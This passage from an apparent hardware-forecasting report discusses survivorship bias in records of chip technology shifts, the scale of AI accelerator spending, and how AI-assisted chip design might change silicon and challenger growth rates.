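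The record also favours survivors. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that were not clearly improving, and Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the company that won the market for AI chips. IBM's superconducting programme left a detailed history because it was large and expensive, but most abandoned challengers probably left little trace. The typical challenger's chances are therefore likely to be worse than the well-documented cases suggest. Similarly, Kott and Perconti note that their study of forecasts did not count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them.

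Far more money is now at stake than in any earlier contest. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, up from under $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023. At that pace, a challenger that took over a fifth of the work at a tenth of its current cost would save buyers about $43 billion a year, while IBM's whole superconducting programme cost about $250 million. Savings this large should keep more challengers funded for longer, which would make a shift more likely than the record suggests. But most of the spending goes to makers of silicon chips, who can use it to redesign their chips more often and make them harder to overtake.

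### AI as a chip designer

AI systems now help design chips, which has no precedent in the earlier shifts. OpenAI says that its Jalapeño accelerator, built with the chip company Broadcom, went from initial design to tape-out (when the finished design goes to the factory) in nine months, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is cutting design cycles of 18 to 24 months to less than a year.

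It is hard to tell how much AI sped up Jalapeño's development. Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the two companies had used AI extensively. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who tested the chip at OpenAI's invitation, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which is much closer to the usual cycle. They were still impressed, because a company's first chip is seldom competitive and they considered this one among the best available.

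Other projects give AI a larger role. *CHIA* (2026), which presents a framework for AI-driven hardware research, cites work in which an agent built a processor able to run Linux, and a later version that built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that a processor called Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, and 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that the AI had not tuned. Both figures come from tests before anyone had made the chip, so they are weaker evidence than measurements on finished hardware.

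People in the industry disagree about what comes next. TMTPost's *想用AI造芯片？芯片工程师笑了* describes a dispute between a researcher at an AI company and sceptical chip engineers. The researcher argues that people divide a design among thousands of specialists because each can keep only so much in mind, a limit that AI does not share. Huxiu points out that most real designs stay inside chip companies, so AI developers have little to train on. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reports that OpenAI is trying to narrow this gap by building a specialised model with the design-software company Synopsys. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that older tools still check the work of the agents sold by the three main design-software companies.

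Faster design would speed up only part of the trend. In the moderate estimate for silicon, better circuits contributed a factor of 1.5 over ten years, and all the drivers together gave growth of 27 percent a year. If AI doubled the circuit factor to 3, total growth would rise to 36 percent a year, giving a 16-fold improvement by 2035 instead of a 9-fold one. Manufacturing would not speed up to match, because factories would still take months to process each batch of wafers.

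AI could help challengers too. If it halved a five-year development period, a new chip that began with a tenfold lead over chips improving 37 percent a year would still lead by 4.6 times at launch, instead of 2.1. *CHIA* also cites a deep-learning software system written entirely by AI agents. If agents can do this routinely, new hardware will no longer need years of programmers' work to match the software that now ties buyers to GPUs. But better design by agents can't eliminate the drift in an analog cell or the light lost in an interferometer, and engineers still have to build and measure new devices to see whether they work.

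The central forecast of 37 percent a year is well above the moderate estimate of 27 percent, so it already relies on some extra source of improvement. AI-assisted design is the most plausible candidate so far. A forecaster who doubts it will provide that improvement should use a lower rate, and one who expects it to speed up all hardware research should raise the upper end of the range.
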